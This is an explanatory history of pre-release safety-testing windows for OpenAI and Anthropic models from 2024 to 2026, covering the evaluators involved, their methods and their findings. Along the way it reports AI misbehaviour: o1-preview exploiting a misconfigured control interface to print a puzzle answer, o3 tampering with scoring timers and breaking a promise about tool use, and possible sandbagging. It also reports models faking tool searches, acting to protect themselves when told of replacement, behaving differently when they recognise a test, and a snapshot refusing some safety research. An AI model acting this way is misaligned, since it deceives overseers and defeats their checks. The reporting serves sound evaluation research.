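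The reports are also evidence on whether US policy caused the decline, because OpenAI squeezed these tests into one week while the 2023 executive order and the companies' voluntary safety promises to the White House were still in force, eight months before Trump revoked the order. William Saunders, a research engineer who left OpenAI in February 2024, said in a podcast interview quoted by the Post that he had already noticed a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet shipping dates. When the newspaper asked the White House about GPT-4o, a spokeswoman replied that President Biden expected companies to meet their commitments.

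## Outside evaluators with days of access, autumn 2024

On September 12, 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, its first "reasoning" models, trained to write out a long chain of thought before answering. o1-preview was an early version of o1, which followed in December. o1-mini was a faster version that was good at programming.

METR tested o1-preview and o1-mini for the ability to act on their own. According to OpenAI (2024), METR received an early checkpoint of o1-preview on August 26, o1-mini on August 28 and a later o1-preview on September 3, and tested until September 9. miclchen counts 12 days of testing for o1-mini and six for o1-preview, leaving out the early checkpoint. The six days included a weekend, so METR had five working days with the later o1-preview, counting both September 3 and September 9.

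Documented access of under a week therefore dates back to more than four months before the US government changed hands in January 2025. Even if METR kept its access until the release, which OpenAI doesn't say, it had only nine days with the later o1-preview. This was still an improvement in one respect, because METR had tested GPT-4o only after OpenAI released the text version.

OpenAI's wider red team had longer. Its members could use various versions of the two models from early August to mid-September, and versions of the full o1 from October to early December. The time they had before release can be compared with the figures for GPT-4 and GPT-4o:

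| Model | Red team's access window before release |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | About six months |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | About ten weeks |
| o1-preview and o1-mini (September 2024) | Five to six weeks |
| o1 (December 2024) | Five to nine weeks |

The ranges for the o1 models are wide because OpenAI gives only rough start dates. On this measure, most of the drop from GPT-4's six months had happened by the end of 2024.

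### Why METR could not set an upper limit

METR gave the models multi-step tasks on a virtual computer. With METR's basic scaffold, both models seemed to struggle to use tools and react to what happened on the computer. They looked better than public models at making sensible plans and at writing a piece of code in one go. METR then adapted the scaffold to these strengths, for example by having the o1 models advise other models. The adapted agents did about as well as the best public model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did with the basic scaffold.

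METR could not confidently say how capable the new models might be. They had apparently only matched a model that anyone could already use, but this was less reassuring than it looks. A little work on the scaffold had made a big difference, so more work might have made another. Many of the remaining failures also looked fixable, and METR thought only a small proportion of o1-preview's failures reflected a real limit of the model. It believed its results underestimated what people could get out of the models with more computing power or a little fine-tuning.

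A METR staff member later explained in an online discussion that such tests can prove that a model has an ability but rarely that it lacks one, because nobody can try every reasonable prompt. Testers can get closer to an upper limit on the model's abilities if the developer gives them an advantage over later users, such as a version that doesn't refuse requests or permission to fine-tune the model. The staff member said developers rarely give outside testers much of an advantage.

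METR also tested agents on seven difficult AI research tasks. The adapted o1-preview agent made some progress on two of them, somewhat less than the best public model did. But speed problems with the connection to o1-preview made the comparison imprecise.

Faults in a test can also make a model look more capable. In its own testing, OpenAI gave a hacking puzzle to a version of o1-preview without the full safety training, but the server the model was supposed to break into failed to start. The model scanned the network and found that a misconfiguration had left a control interface open on the machine running the tests. It used this interface to start a new copy of the puzzle with a command that printed the answer. Someone who looked only at the score would have thought the model had solved the puzzle as intended.

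### Should ten days be enough?

People discussing OpenAI's September report online rounded METR's access to about ten days. One asked why an evaluator would need longer if it only had to plug the model into its existing tests and run them.

Others replied that METR had to find and work around failures unrelated to the model's ability, and that ten days had evidently not been enough. Such tests are meant partly to warn people when a model crosses a danger threshold. If evaluators need weeks to learn how to test each new kind of model, the warning may come after its release. On this view, governments should require a long enough testing period, and officials who can stop a release should see the results.

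METR already had its tasks and a published method, but it still ran out of time to work out why the models were failing. These were a new kind of model, though, and an evaluator that had already adapted its scaffold to o1-preview would have a head start with the next reasoning model. Ten days might then be enough.

A developer could also set its warning threshold well below the level it considers dangerous, to allow for what testers miss. It would then need to know how much they usually miss, which is hard to measure before release. The METR staff member said that o1-preview's programming ability improved substantially after release because people built better scaffolds for it.

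### The joint US and UK government tests

US AISI and UK AISI also worked together that autumn to test an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on October 22, and the full o1, which OpenAI released on December 5. The institutes ran separate tests, helped each other interpret the results and gave each developer their initial findings before release.

US AISI and UK AISI tested Claude in four areas: biology, cyberattacks, software and AI development, and how well its safeguards held up. Their report includes only US AISI's biology results, because UK AISI chose not to publish its own. US AISI used multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research. Without tools, Claude did significantly worse than human experts in every category except reading tables from research papers. With tools, it beat the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences, so a test without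 tools would have seriously understated its abilities.

US AISI and UK AISI (2024) tested o1 in the same areas, except safeguards. The version they tested lacked some of the safeguards OpenAI planned for the public one. It also had trouble calling tools and formatting its output, much like the models METR had tested.

The institutes say both tests took place during "a limited period of access" but don't give its length, so neither test is in miclchen's list. They call their findings preliminary and partial, and expect users to find techniques that improve on the measured performance. They say that testing for longer, with more resources and more kinds of scaffold, could give clearer conclusions. US AISI therefore said publicly, while the Biden administration was still in office, that its time was limited.

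Their account of the o1 test shows where the time went:

1. Staff ran early versions of the tests on a practice set of tasks and read the results by hand.
2. They changed the prompts and the software to fix the problems they found.
3. They ran the full set of tests.
4. Some problems remained, so they returned to the practice set to reduce them.
5. They ran the full set again and wrote their report.

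The institutes describe only one full run for Claude, followed by corrections to a small number of tasks. The extra round for o1 shows why the same number of days can be enough for one model and too few for another.

US AISI had o1 try 40 hacking puzzles ten times each, and experts from US AISI, the National Security Agency and the US government's cybersecurity agency read records of the attempts. o1 solved 18 of the puzzles (45 per cent) at least once, while the best of the older models in the comparison solved 14 (35 per cent).

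UK AISI used 47 other hacking challenges, most of which it had kept private. On the tasks rated "technical non-expert", o1 scored 79 per cent, against 90 per cent for the best older model. It tied at 46 per cent on the next level up. Someone who saw only one institute's results could have reached a different conclusion from someone who saw only the other's about whether o1 was better at hacking than older models.

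### Which version of o1 did the testers have?

OpenAI published a new system card with o1 on December 5. Some of the results looked odd because the finished model did worse on hacking tests than its preview had. OpenAI (2024) reports that o1 solved 13 per cent of the college-level puzzles and 13 per cent of the professional ones, while o1-preview had solved 25 and 16 per cent. OpenAI attributed the gap largely to o1-preview being better at following instructions.

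OpenAI probably didn't run these tests on the released version of o1. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon wrote that the company had tested an earlier checkpoint, and that the released o1 was better than the preview "in every meaningful way". He said OpenAI hadn't redone the tests because rapid progress meant it had to write these reports more often. He added that the tests were meant to certify that a model wasn't dangerous, not to show off what it could do.

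The blogger thezvi quoted these posts in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* and objected that this made things worse. In thezvi's view, a test meant to certify that o1 was not dangerous should use the version people would get, because a weaker version could pass when the released one would fail. On December 11, thezvi asked OpenAI which results applied to the released model, and had received no substantive answer two days later.

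Some of thezvi's criticism went too far. OpenAI did write in the system card that it had used a "near-final" model for the catastrophic-risk tests, though it labelled the results simply "o1". The web version of the card (OpenAI, 2024) lists the checkpoint used for each set of tests. OpenAI ran the refusal tests on the released model, which thezvi had doubted, and the catastrophic-risk tests and external red teaming on the near-final one.

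thezvi also assumed that METR had tested the finished o1. The METR staff member corrected this, saying that METR had received an earlier checkpoint and had tested neither the released o1 nor o1 pro, a stronger version that OpenAI launched alongside it. An outside evaluator had tested an unfinished model before, since the Alignment Research Center never had the final GPT-4. But this time OpenAI's own tests for catastrophic risks had the same problem.

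OpenAI says the two checkpoints shared the same base model and the later one was only somewhat better at following instructions and producing the right format, so it judged that the earlier results still applied. This would be a good argument for a test of what a model knows about biology, but it is much weaker for tests in which the model has to operate tools, because those two skills were what the earlier versions of o1 were bad at.

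OpenAI's own September results also show that tests of a near-final model can understate what the final model can do. When the company reran its hacking tests on the final o1-preview, the share of professional puzzles solved rose from 2.5 per cent for the near-final version to 7.3 per cent. On high-school puzzles, it rose from 26.7 to 43 per cent. OpenAI still rated the risk low, so the late improvement didn't change the decision, but it could have if the model had been closer to the threshold.

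METR's results for o1 followed the same pattern as in September. With a simple scaffold, o1 did worse than a public model. With an adapted scaffold, which included choosing among six options at each step, it did better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the simple scaffold, and about as well as people who had two hours per task. METR did not consider this an upper limit either. It estimated that around 70 per cent of the remaining failures were probably spurious, caused by problems such as misused tools rather than a lack of ability.

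thezvi took this to mean that o1 could easily do far better. The METR staff member was more cautious, because METR counts many things as spurious that are hard to fix. With earlier models, about half of such problems had been fixable with a small amount of work. If the same was true of o1, a little more work would have removed the cause of about a third of all its failures (0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35), though the model might then have failed some of those tasks for other reasons.

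OpenAI could have saved METR some of this work, without delaying the release, by sharing the tool formats it had used in training o1. METR had to find out by trial and error which formats the model expected. Apollo Research, which tested o1 for scheming, couldn't read its chain of thought and had to prompt the model for short summaries of its reasoning. OpenAI gives no dates for either organisation's access to o1, so outsiders can't tell whether they had more time than METR had in September.

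## January to April 2025: reports of days, and the windows that were documented

On April 11, 2025, five days before OpenAI released its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, the Financial Times reported that the company had cut the time and resources it put into safety testing. Eight people familiar with the testing told the newspaper that OpenAI's staff and outside groups had recently had "just days" to evaluate the company's newest models, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a summary on Investing.com. *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (Chivers, 2025) reports that months had previously been the norm.

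ChainCatcher's *British media* (2025) relayed that OpenAI hoped to release o3 the following week, which left some testers less than a week for their checks. The Decoder left out the word "some" and wrote that testers had "just days" for o3, as if this were true of all of them. This was compared with GPT-4's six months, which covered retraining as well as testing.

One person who knew how OpenAI had developed and tested o3 told the newspaper, "We had more thorough safety testing when [the technology] was less important." According to Windows Central, the same person called the faster pace "reckless" and blamed it on growing demand.

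The sources said OpenAI wanted to keep up with competitors. The summaries name Google, Meta and xAI, and two also name DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose cheap reasoning model had come out in January. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* notes that neither Britain nor the US had binding rules for such models. But they had none when OpenAI tested GPT-4 either, so the lack of rules can't by itself explain why testing got shorter.

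Eight sources is a large number for a story like this, but they were anonymous, and none of the summaries gives a start or end date for any test.

### Fine-tuned models and early checkpoints

The sources also complained about which versions OpenAI tested. The company had committed to building special versions of its models to measure how much they could help with misuse, such as making a biological weapon. This takes custom datasets, fine-tuning and outside experts. According to The Decoder, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models. In its safety report on o3-mini, a small reasoning model from January 2025, OpenAI said that GPT-4o could solve a particular biological task after fine-tuning, but gave no such result for any newer model.

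Steven Adler had made a similar complaint in *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*. He wrote that only OpenAI had committed to testing versions trained for a specific task, and that there was limited evidence that it did so. A reader objected that the most capable version of a model doesn't exist yet when the company releases it, because people keep building better scaffolds. The reply was that this is generally true, but companies sometimes already have specialised versions in-house and don't seem to test those either.

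OpenAI told the Financial Times that there is no agreed standard for this kind of fine-tuning, and that it follows best practice and documents what it does. The system card published with o3 and o4-mini shows that OpenAI did some special training. The company made "helpful-only" versions of the models, which don't refuse dangerous requests, and tested them on biology.

The results differed greatly depending on which version was tested. On long written questions about making a biological threat, the versions meant for release refused every step of operational planning, while the helpful-only versions scored above 20 per cent on all five stages, from choosing an agent to releasing it. On another test, about fixing faulty laboratory procedures, a helpful-only o3 with web access was the only version to beat the median expert with a PhD.

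City AM reported that some OpenAI researchers thought the company no longer rigorously tested for risks like biological weapons. That is hard to reconcile with a system card that describes four biology tests, unless "rigorously" referred to specialised testing. The narrower complaint about specialised testing still holds, because training a model not to refuse doesn't make it better at biology, and an attacker with money and a good dataset might do both.

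The other complaint was that OpenAI tested checkpoints and later changed them. A former technical employee called this bad practice. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. It had given the same defence when the problem came up with o1 in December 2024.

By spring, OpenAI had at least partly changed its testing. OpenAI (2025) reports that it ran a last round of automated tests on the launched version of GPT-4.5 and on the launch candidates of o3 and o4-mini. METR had earlier checkpoints in both cases. OpenAI writes that outside assessors of o3 and o4-mini also received the launch candidates, but the METR results it describes come from earlier versions. The complaint about testing earlier versions therefore applied more to METR's results than to OpenAI's automated ones.

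### Can automation make up for lost weeks?

OpenAI's main reply was that automation had made its testing faster. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI expanded on this when it revised its Preparedness Framework on April 15. It said it could now improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so its testing had to keep pace. It also said it had built a growing set of automated tests, and that experts still did "deep dives" to check that the tests measured the right things.

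This is convincing for some tests. OpenAI's hacking puzzles need computers but hardly any people. Given 12 attempts at each puzzle, GPT-4.5 solved 2 per cent of the professional-level ones. Seven weeks later, o3 solved 59 per cent, an improvement large enough to detect without months of testing. Human work can also be reused. OpenAI had 19 scientists with PhDs answer its questions about laboratory procedures, and it can compare every later model with their scores.

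Automation also makes it practical to test a model many times. OpenAI ran its automated tests throughout the training of GPT-4.5, o3 and o4-mini, so it could spot a worrying trend long before launch. A final automated run is also the obvious remedy for the checkpoint problem.

But existing tests become less useful as models improve. OpenAI wrote that its long biology questions were close to saturation, meaning that models did so well on them that the scores were no longer very informative. On a set of virology questions, even GPT-4o beat the average human. At the same time, OpenAI thought its models were "on the cusp" of being able to meaningfully help novices make known biological threats, which would have put them in its high-risk category. A company most needs tests that can distinguish between models when they are this close to a risk threshold, and experts have to write those tests.

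OpenAI saved time on GPT-4.5 in another way, by reusing prompts from its red teaming of earlier models instead of asking people to attack the new model directly. It reasoned that those prompts were still hard enough to be informative. On one set, GPT-4.5 gave safe answers 51 per cent of the time, o1 63 per cent and o3-mini 26 per cent. OpenAI says o3-mini's low score is no surprise, because testers developed those prompts by attacking that model alone.

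Reusing these attacks is a problem if a model does worst on attacks that people designed for it, because GPT-4.5 might have scored much lower than 51 per cent against people attacking it directly. But a second set of attacks, which OpenAI had made for its "deep research" tool, doesn't show the same pattern. Deep research scored 67 per cent on that set, almost matching the best model, o1, which scored 68.

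Automated scoring can also go wrong when the model cheats. METR found that o3 tried to game the scoring in roughly 1 per cent of its attempts. In one task, which was to make a calculation run faster on a graphics chip, o3 successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 attempts, for example by changing the timer so that it recorded an impossibly short time. METR scored successful cheating as zero, but someone had to notice it first. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the result still depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating.

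### Simulating a release before it happens

The best later evidence for OpenAI's reply is a method it calls deployment simulation. It described the method in OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), fourteen months after the Financial Times article. The technical details are in a paper by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. It works like this:

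1. Take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations with an older model, and strip out the information that identifies users.
2. Cut off each conversation after a message from the user.
3. Have the new model write the next reply.
4. Use another model to search these replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and to count the known kinds.
5. After the release, count the same things in real conversations to see how good the forecast was.

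If 10 in 100,000 simulated replies contain a certain kind of misbehaviour, the forecast is that 10 in 100,000 real ones will too. Testers don't have to guess which prompts will cause trouble, and more computing power gives more coverage. Building the system takes a one-time effort.

Williams and colleagues tried this on four releases of the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tool use. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts before looking at the real figures, although the forecasts reflected a change they made to the software after the release. They made their forecasts for the other three releases in hindsight.

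The median error was a factor of 1.5, so for a true rate of 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or about 7. When the rate of some kind of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases.

Predictions based on OpenAI's standard "challenging prompts" were right in 7 of 13 cases, about what chance would produce. OpenAI chooses these prompts because they made earlier models misbehave, and it uses them for system cards and launch decisions. The result weakens the claim that quick automated tests can replace longer testing. However, OpenAI designed the prompts to stress models rather than to forecast how often they misbehave, and the comparison covers GPT-5 models, not o3.

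Deployment simulation was also no more accurate, on average, than simply assuming that the new model would misbehave exactly as often as the last one, although it was more accurate for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour. It did better where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, which is where a developer would most want a warning. In those cases, it was more accurate in 8 of 11 comparisons.

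The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. Williams and colleagues think this happened mostly because the simulation didn't match the real ChatGPT closely enough. They estimate that with a perfect match, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They also found that a simulation would have revealed calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 introduced it, but they worked this out afterwards and for only one fairly common behaviour.

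One clear advantage is that models mostly can't tell they're being tested. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1 per cent of the simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4 per cent of real conversations and 99 to 100 per cent of traditional tests.

OpenAI has also tried the method on programming agents. It can't safely let an unreleased model act on live systems, so it used another language model to simulate the tools, with access to the original code and records of earlier tool responses. When a model had to pick the real record from a pair, it chose the simulated one 49.5 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

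OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of a million has only about a one-in-ten chance of including it. The prompts also come from users of an older model, so they may not cover what people will try with a new ability. OpenAI says the method complements red teaming and targeted tests for rare, severe risks but doesn't replace them.

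Outside evaluators can't easily use it either, since they don't have OpenAI's conversations. Williams and colleagues tried public conversations from 2023 and 2024 instead. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, which may still be good enough for a rough check.

Automation did improve, and OpenAI was right that a test's quality needn't depend on how long it takes. But deployment simulation measures how often a model misbehaves with ordinary users, not how far a determined person could get towards making a weapon with the model's help, which was the danger the fine-tuning tests were meant to assess. OpenAI also didn't report using deployment simulation in its tests of o3.

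### METR's time with GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3

While the press was relying on anonymous sources, METR and the developers had published some actual periods:

| Model | Time | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | 7 days | METR's access to an earlier checkpoint |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | One week for most of the work | METR's working time |
| o3 and o4-mini (April 2025) | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR | The period of METR's work |

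OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on February 27, a week after METR received a checkpoint of the model. METR ran what OpenAI's system card calls "quick experiments", using a scaffold it had optimised for o1. It estimated that GPT-4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person about 30 minutes.

OpenAI shared some of its own test results to help METR interpret its findings. METR's measurements were consistent with those results, placing GPT-4.5 between GPT-4o and o1, and METR thought this way of checking a developer's results was promising. It's a sensible use of a short window because evaluators who can see the developer's figures don't have to measure everything from scratch, though they rely on the developer to choose which figures to share.

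GPT-4.5 also arguably needed less testing, because missing a dangerous capability in a model matters less when a stronger one is already public. Although GPT-4.5 was OpenAI's largest language model, the company said it was "not a frontier model", because it did worse than o1, o3-mini and deep research on most of the dangerous-capability tests.

For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, miclchen quotes METR as writing that it did most of the work "in a single week". This is closer to active testing time than to an access window. METR published its report on April 4, more than a month after Anthropic released the model. METR doesn't say in the quoted sentence whether the week came before or after the release, so the quote is weak evidence of how long Anthropic allowed for testing before launch.

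METR had longer to test o3 and o4-mini. It estimated o3's 50 per cent time horizon at about an hour and a half, three times GPT-4.5's, and o4-mini's at about an hour and a quarter. Both did better than any other public model and exceeded what METR had projected from earlier trends. METR didn't think the results pointed to a significant risk of catastrophe.

METR was less sure that it had seen everything o3 could do. A model that cheats on tests might also deliberately do badly on them, which researchers call sandbagging. METR noticed no sign of this in o3's output, but the output wouldn't necessarily show it. Detecting sandbagging reliably would probably require analysing the model's internal reasoning, so extra weeks with the same access might not have helped much.

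### Fifteen days or three weeks?

OpenAI wrote that METR's work on o3 and o4-mini "spanned 15 days", while METR wrote that it had taken "only three weeks". Three weeks contain 15 working days, so OpenAI may have counted only working days, but neither organisation has explained the difference.

OpenAI reported that METR had access to GPT-4.5 for 7 days, and METR said it received the checkpoint a week before release, so OpenAI must have counted calendar days. This is some evidence that it did the same in April, when 15 days would be just over two weeks. In that case, METR's figure may include time for preparing its tests or writing its report that OpenAI left out.

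The disagreement amounts to about one working week, since fifteen calendar days contain 10 or 11 working days and three full weeks contain 15. That could be a big difference for an evaluator who has to read through failed attempts and look for cheating.

METR published its results on April 16, the day OpenAI released the models. If its work took 15 calendar days and ended by then, it began no later than April 2, at least nine days before the Financial Times article came out. METR therefore can't have been among the testers who had less than a week in total, though it may have had less than a week with the final versions.

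### Who had less than a week?

OpenAI's system card names several other outside testers of o3 and o4-mini but doesn't give the length of any of their testing periods. Apollo Research tested for deception. In one of its tests, o3 promised not to use a certain tool and then used it. Pattern Labs, a security company, tested the models on 36 hacking challenges, of which o3 solved 23 but none of the four hardest. The US and British government institutes also had early access, so the US government was still testing models three months after Trump revoked the 2023 executive order.

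Any of these groups might have had less than a week, and so might individual red teamers or OpenAI's own staff. OpenAI did not publish how long its internal evaluations of GPT-4.5, o3 or o4-mini lasted. The start of an evaluation period would be hard to define for automated tests that run throughout training. The complaints about having only days may refer just to work on the launch candidates.

The press report and the documents both show that outside testing now took days or a few weeks, and that METR worked on unfinished versions, but they differ on how long earlier testing took. The Financial Times contrasted days with months, and ChainCatcher's summary dates the longer testing to "a few months ago". That date can't be right for METR, which had 12 days to test o1-mini and 6 to test the later checkpoint of o1-preview before their September 2024 releases. The next OpenAI models for which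 METR's testing time is documented are GPT-4.5, with 7 days, and o3, with at least 15, so its time did not shrink steadily between the autumn and April. The testing that took months was the red teaming of GPT-4, two years earlier.

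## From GPT-5 to the 2026 releases: longer access at OpenAI, about a week or less at Anthropic

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, less than four months after o3. According to miclchen's list, METR received a first checkpoint on July 10, 28 days before the release, and shared preliminary results 22 days later, on August 1. The 28-day window is apparently the longest documented for any recent model, though METR may have lost access before the release.

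The other published figures for this period are shorter:

| Release | Outside evaluator | Published length |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 7, 2025) | METR | Three weeks of work, starting 28 days before release |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 29, 2025) | UK AISI, Apollo Research | Less than a week each |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 24, 2025) | UK AISI | 8 days |
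| Claude Opus 4.5 | CAISI | One-week window |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 5, 2026) | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | CAISI | One-week window |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | 8 days |

It is unclear whether OpenAI gives evaluators more time than Anthropic does, because the two companies' figures come mostly from different evaluators. Only METR has published times for both, and it reported about a week at each for the models of February 2025. Its time at OpenAI later grew to two or three weeks, but there is no later figure for its time with a Claude model. SecureBio had eight days with GPT-5.5, the same as UK AISI had with Opus 4.5.

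### What changed with GPT-5

METR says it worked on GPT-5 for three weeks, the same time it gives for o3. Its chief executive, Beth Barnes, wrote that METR could do a more meaningful evaluation than with past models due to "increased access" to information "(plus improved evals science)". *GPT-5 is no slowdown*, an issue of the weekly AI newsletter Transformer, quotes her as adding that OpenAI should get credit for sharing sensitive information.

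METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes two new methods. In the first, an AI model reviewed GPT-5's written reasoning. This review helped METR judge that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, and it caught many cases of cheating. With o3, METR had thought it would probably need to analyse the model's internal reasoning to rule out deliberate underperformance, so the deeper access to GPT-5 helped in a way that extra weeks of testing could not have.

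The second was an "assurance checklist", a list of questions for OpenAI about the model and its training. METR used such a checklist again in November and published a summary of the answers. OpenAI stated, for example, that it had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities, that it had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically, and that it knew of no evidence directly contradicting METR's main results. Learning about such techniques from the developer can save an evaluator days of trial and error, which is how METR had to discover the tool formats that o1 expected. But METR assumed the answers were true and did not verify them.

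METR concluded that GPT-5, and modest further development beyond it, was very unlikely to lead to either of two dangers: AI that speeds up AI researchers more than tenfold, or "rogue replication", in which a model gets the computers and money it needs to run without people and resists being shut down.

Other testers also had weeks with GPT-5. Microsoft's red team of more than 70 experts tested several checkpoints, but Microsoft is OpenAI's largest investor, so the team was not independent. Another red team spent two weeks testing for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read.

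In the same week, OpenAI released its first open-weight models since 2019, which anyone can download and retrain. A company can't recall such a model once it is released, so it has more reason to find the dangers beforehand. According to Transformer, OpenAI tested how dangerous they could become by deliberately training them to be as good as possible at biology and hacking. It judged that releasing them might add a small amount of new biological risk. In April, sources had told the Financial Times that the company had done this kind of test only with older and weaker models. The duration of the new test is not public.

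### A bug on the ninth day

METR published a dated log of its two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025:

- November 4: METR gets an early checkpoint.
- November 5: It gets a version with visible reasoning and sends OpenAI the checklist.
- November 7: It gets a second checkpoint.
- November 10: OpenAI answers the most important questions.
- November 11: OpenAI tells METR that the second checkpoint is the final one.
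- November 12: OpenAI warns that a bug may have affected that checkpoint, and that METR should ideally run its tests again.
- November 14: METR sends OpenAI a preliminary report.

METR collected the main results for its published report after the warning. It had three working days from the warning to the preliminary report, counting both of those days, though it may have run more tests before publishing the final version on November 19. In the earlier days, METR had used failed runs by an early checkpoint to find out which of its tasks were faulty. An evaluator with only one week would have been preparing its report when news of the bug arrived.

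Automation helped METR check for cheating. A program based on GPT-5 screened 385 runs and flagged 27, and staff read those 27 and confirmed cheating in 14. Counting the 14 as successes would have raised the estimated time horizon from about 2 hours 45 minutes to 3 hours 48 minutes. The program had caught 95 per cent of the cheating cases METR already knew about.

Deliberate underperformance was harder to check for. METR examined 81 transcripts with visible reasoning and found no sign of it, but called the sample limited and said it was not as confident as it would like. It hoped to check the reasoning in all its main runs in future, and more time would have helped with that.

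### Claude Sonnet 4.5: "fairly short notice"

UK AISI got an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Monday, September 22, 2025, and Anthropic released the model the following Monday. According to a paper by Stein and colleagues, UK AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week to test the model. In its *System Card* (2025) for the model, Anthropic includes summaries of both groups' findings, which they sent "on fairly short notice", and thanks its outside testers for their results, "often with a very rapid turnaround".

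UK AISI called its work a "preliminary exploration". It put Sonnet 4.5 in situations where the model learned that another would replace it, and recorded how often the model acted to protect itself. Sonnet 4.5 did so 1.9 times less often than Sonnet 4 and 3.3 times less often than Opus 4.1. Apollo tested for strategic deception and found none in Sonnet 4.5, while the comparison models deceived in up to 12 per cent of cases, depending on the task.

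These are good results, but the model often recognised that it was being tested. In UK AISI's scenarios, it mentioned this without prompting 16.6 per cent of the time, compared with 3.5 per cent for Sonnet 4 and 1.6 per cent for Opus 4.1. Apollo found unambiguous references to testing in 58 per cent of cases, up from 22 per cent for Opus 4.1. In some of Apollo's tests, the model was also more likely to be honest on runs where its reasoning showed strong suspicion of being tested. Apollo therefore couldn't rule out that the low deception rate was partly due to the model recognising the tests.

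The testers would have needed more realistic scenarios to settle that. UK AISI had started varying the key features of its scenarios to see which ones mattered. It could begin quickly because Anthropic had shared a pre-release version of its own tool for testing behaviour.

Anthropic thought the evidence of good behaviour was sound, mainly because the model behaved much the same during late training, in tests, and in real use by staff and outside pilot users. An automated monitor had checked about a tenth of the model's actions while staff used it for programming. Many less obvious test scenarios had also not made the model suspicious. This is a fair argument, but it depends mostly on evidence only Anthropic had.

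Anthropic doesn't say how long its own testing lasted, and the length would be hard to define because it tested several snapshots during training, including some without safety training. For its capability assessment, it used the best score from any snapshot. This is a cautious way to deal with the checkpoint problem, because an earlier version's higher score still counts if a late change makes the model worse at a test.

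### Claude Opus 4.5: eight days

UK AISI began testing Claude Opus 4.5 on November 13, eleven days before its release, and tested it for eight days, or six working days if the eight include November 13. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes a much more realistic test than the one in September.

The institute built a simulated copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The simulation was meant to seem real to the tested model, which was given the role of a research assistant inside Anthropic. Another AI model played the user and generated the tools' responses. The tasks were to improve, change or monitor an AI model, sometimes the tested model itself, and each gave the tested model a chance to do the work badly on purpose. To build the copy, the institute studied the requests the real tool sends and took examples of ordinary work from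 its own staff's use of the tool. An evaluator can do most of this before a new model arrives.

Souly and colleagues found no sabotage by a pre-release snapshot of Opus 4.5 or by three other models. An automated grader flagged some cases, but people reviewed a sample of these and found only false alarms. The snapshot sometimes refused to help with safety research, for example when the aim was to make models less autonomous.

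The simulation was convincing on ordinary programming tasks. Given one real session and one simulated one, the most accurate model identified the simulated one only 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The sabotage scenarios still looked more like tests than real work did. Souly and colleagues think this may be unavoidable, because many of the risks arise only in high-stakes jobs that models probably don't do yet, and a model could reasonably suspect that such a job is a test.

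They also ran short of access to the snapshot, so for one comparison they used the released Opus 4.5 instead, citing "availability issues".

### Apollo gives no assessment of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on February 5, 2026. UK AISI had an early snapshot for three working days, and CAISI had a one-week window, as it had for Opus 4.5. Apollo Research received a first checkpoint on Saturday, January 24, and a second on Monday, January 26. According to miclchen, Apollo has indicated that its testing time was shorter than the gap between those dates and the launch.

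Apollo declined to give a formal assessment. The model kept remarking that it was in a test, so Apollo could not learn much from its existing tests about how the model would behave outside one. Apollo would have had to develop new experiments, which it expected to take "a significant amount of time".

This is the clearest case in this history of an outside evaluator reaching no conclusion for lack of time. Another week might not have been enough, because nobody had a reliable way to test a model that recognises tests, and inventing one might have taken Apollo months. Anthropic could have delayed the release but chose to go ahead without a conclusion from Apollo.

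UK AISI did report results after its three days, presumably because it already had its tests from November. It found that Opus 4.6 made fewer remarks about being tested than Opus 4.5 but was better at recognising a test when asked, so counting only the remarks would have wrongly suggested that test awareness was declining.

### GPT-5.5: eight days, 22 hours of conversation

SecureBio had access to two pre-release checkpoints of GPT-5.5 from April 2 to April 9, 2026. Unusually, its report also includes the time spent actively testing. Three staff members with PhDs and a combined 36 years of laboratory experience in virology and microbiology spent about 22 hours in total talking with the model.

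That is a little over seven hours each, less than any of GPT-4's outside experts had reported. But SecureBio's people had notes from earlier models to compare with, and a large set of automated tests ran alongside their conversations.

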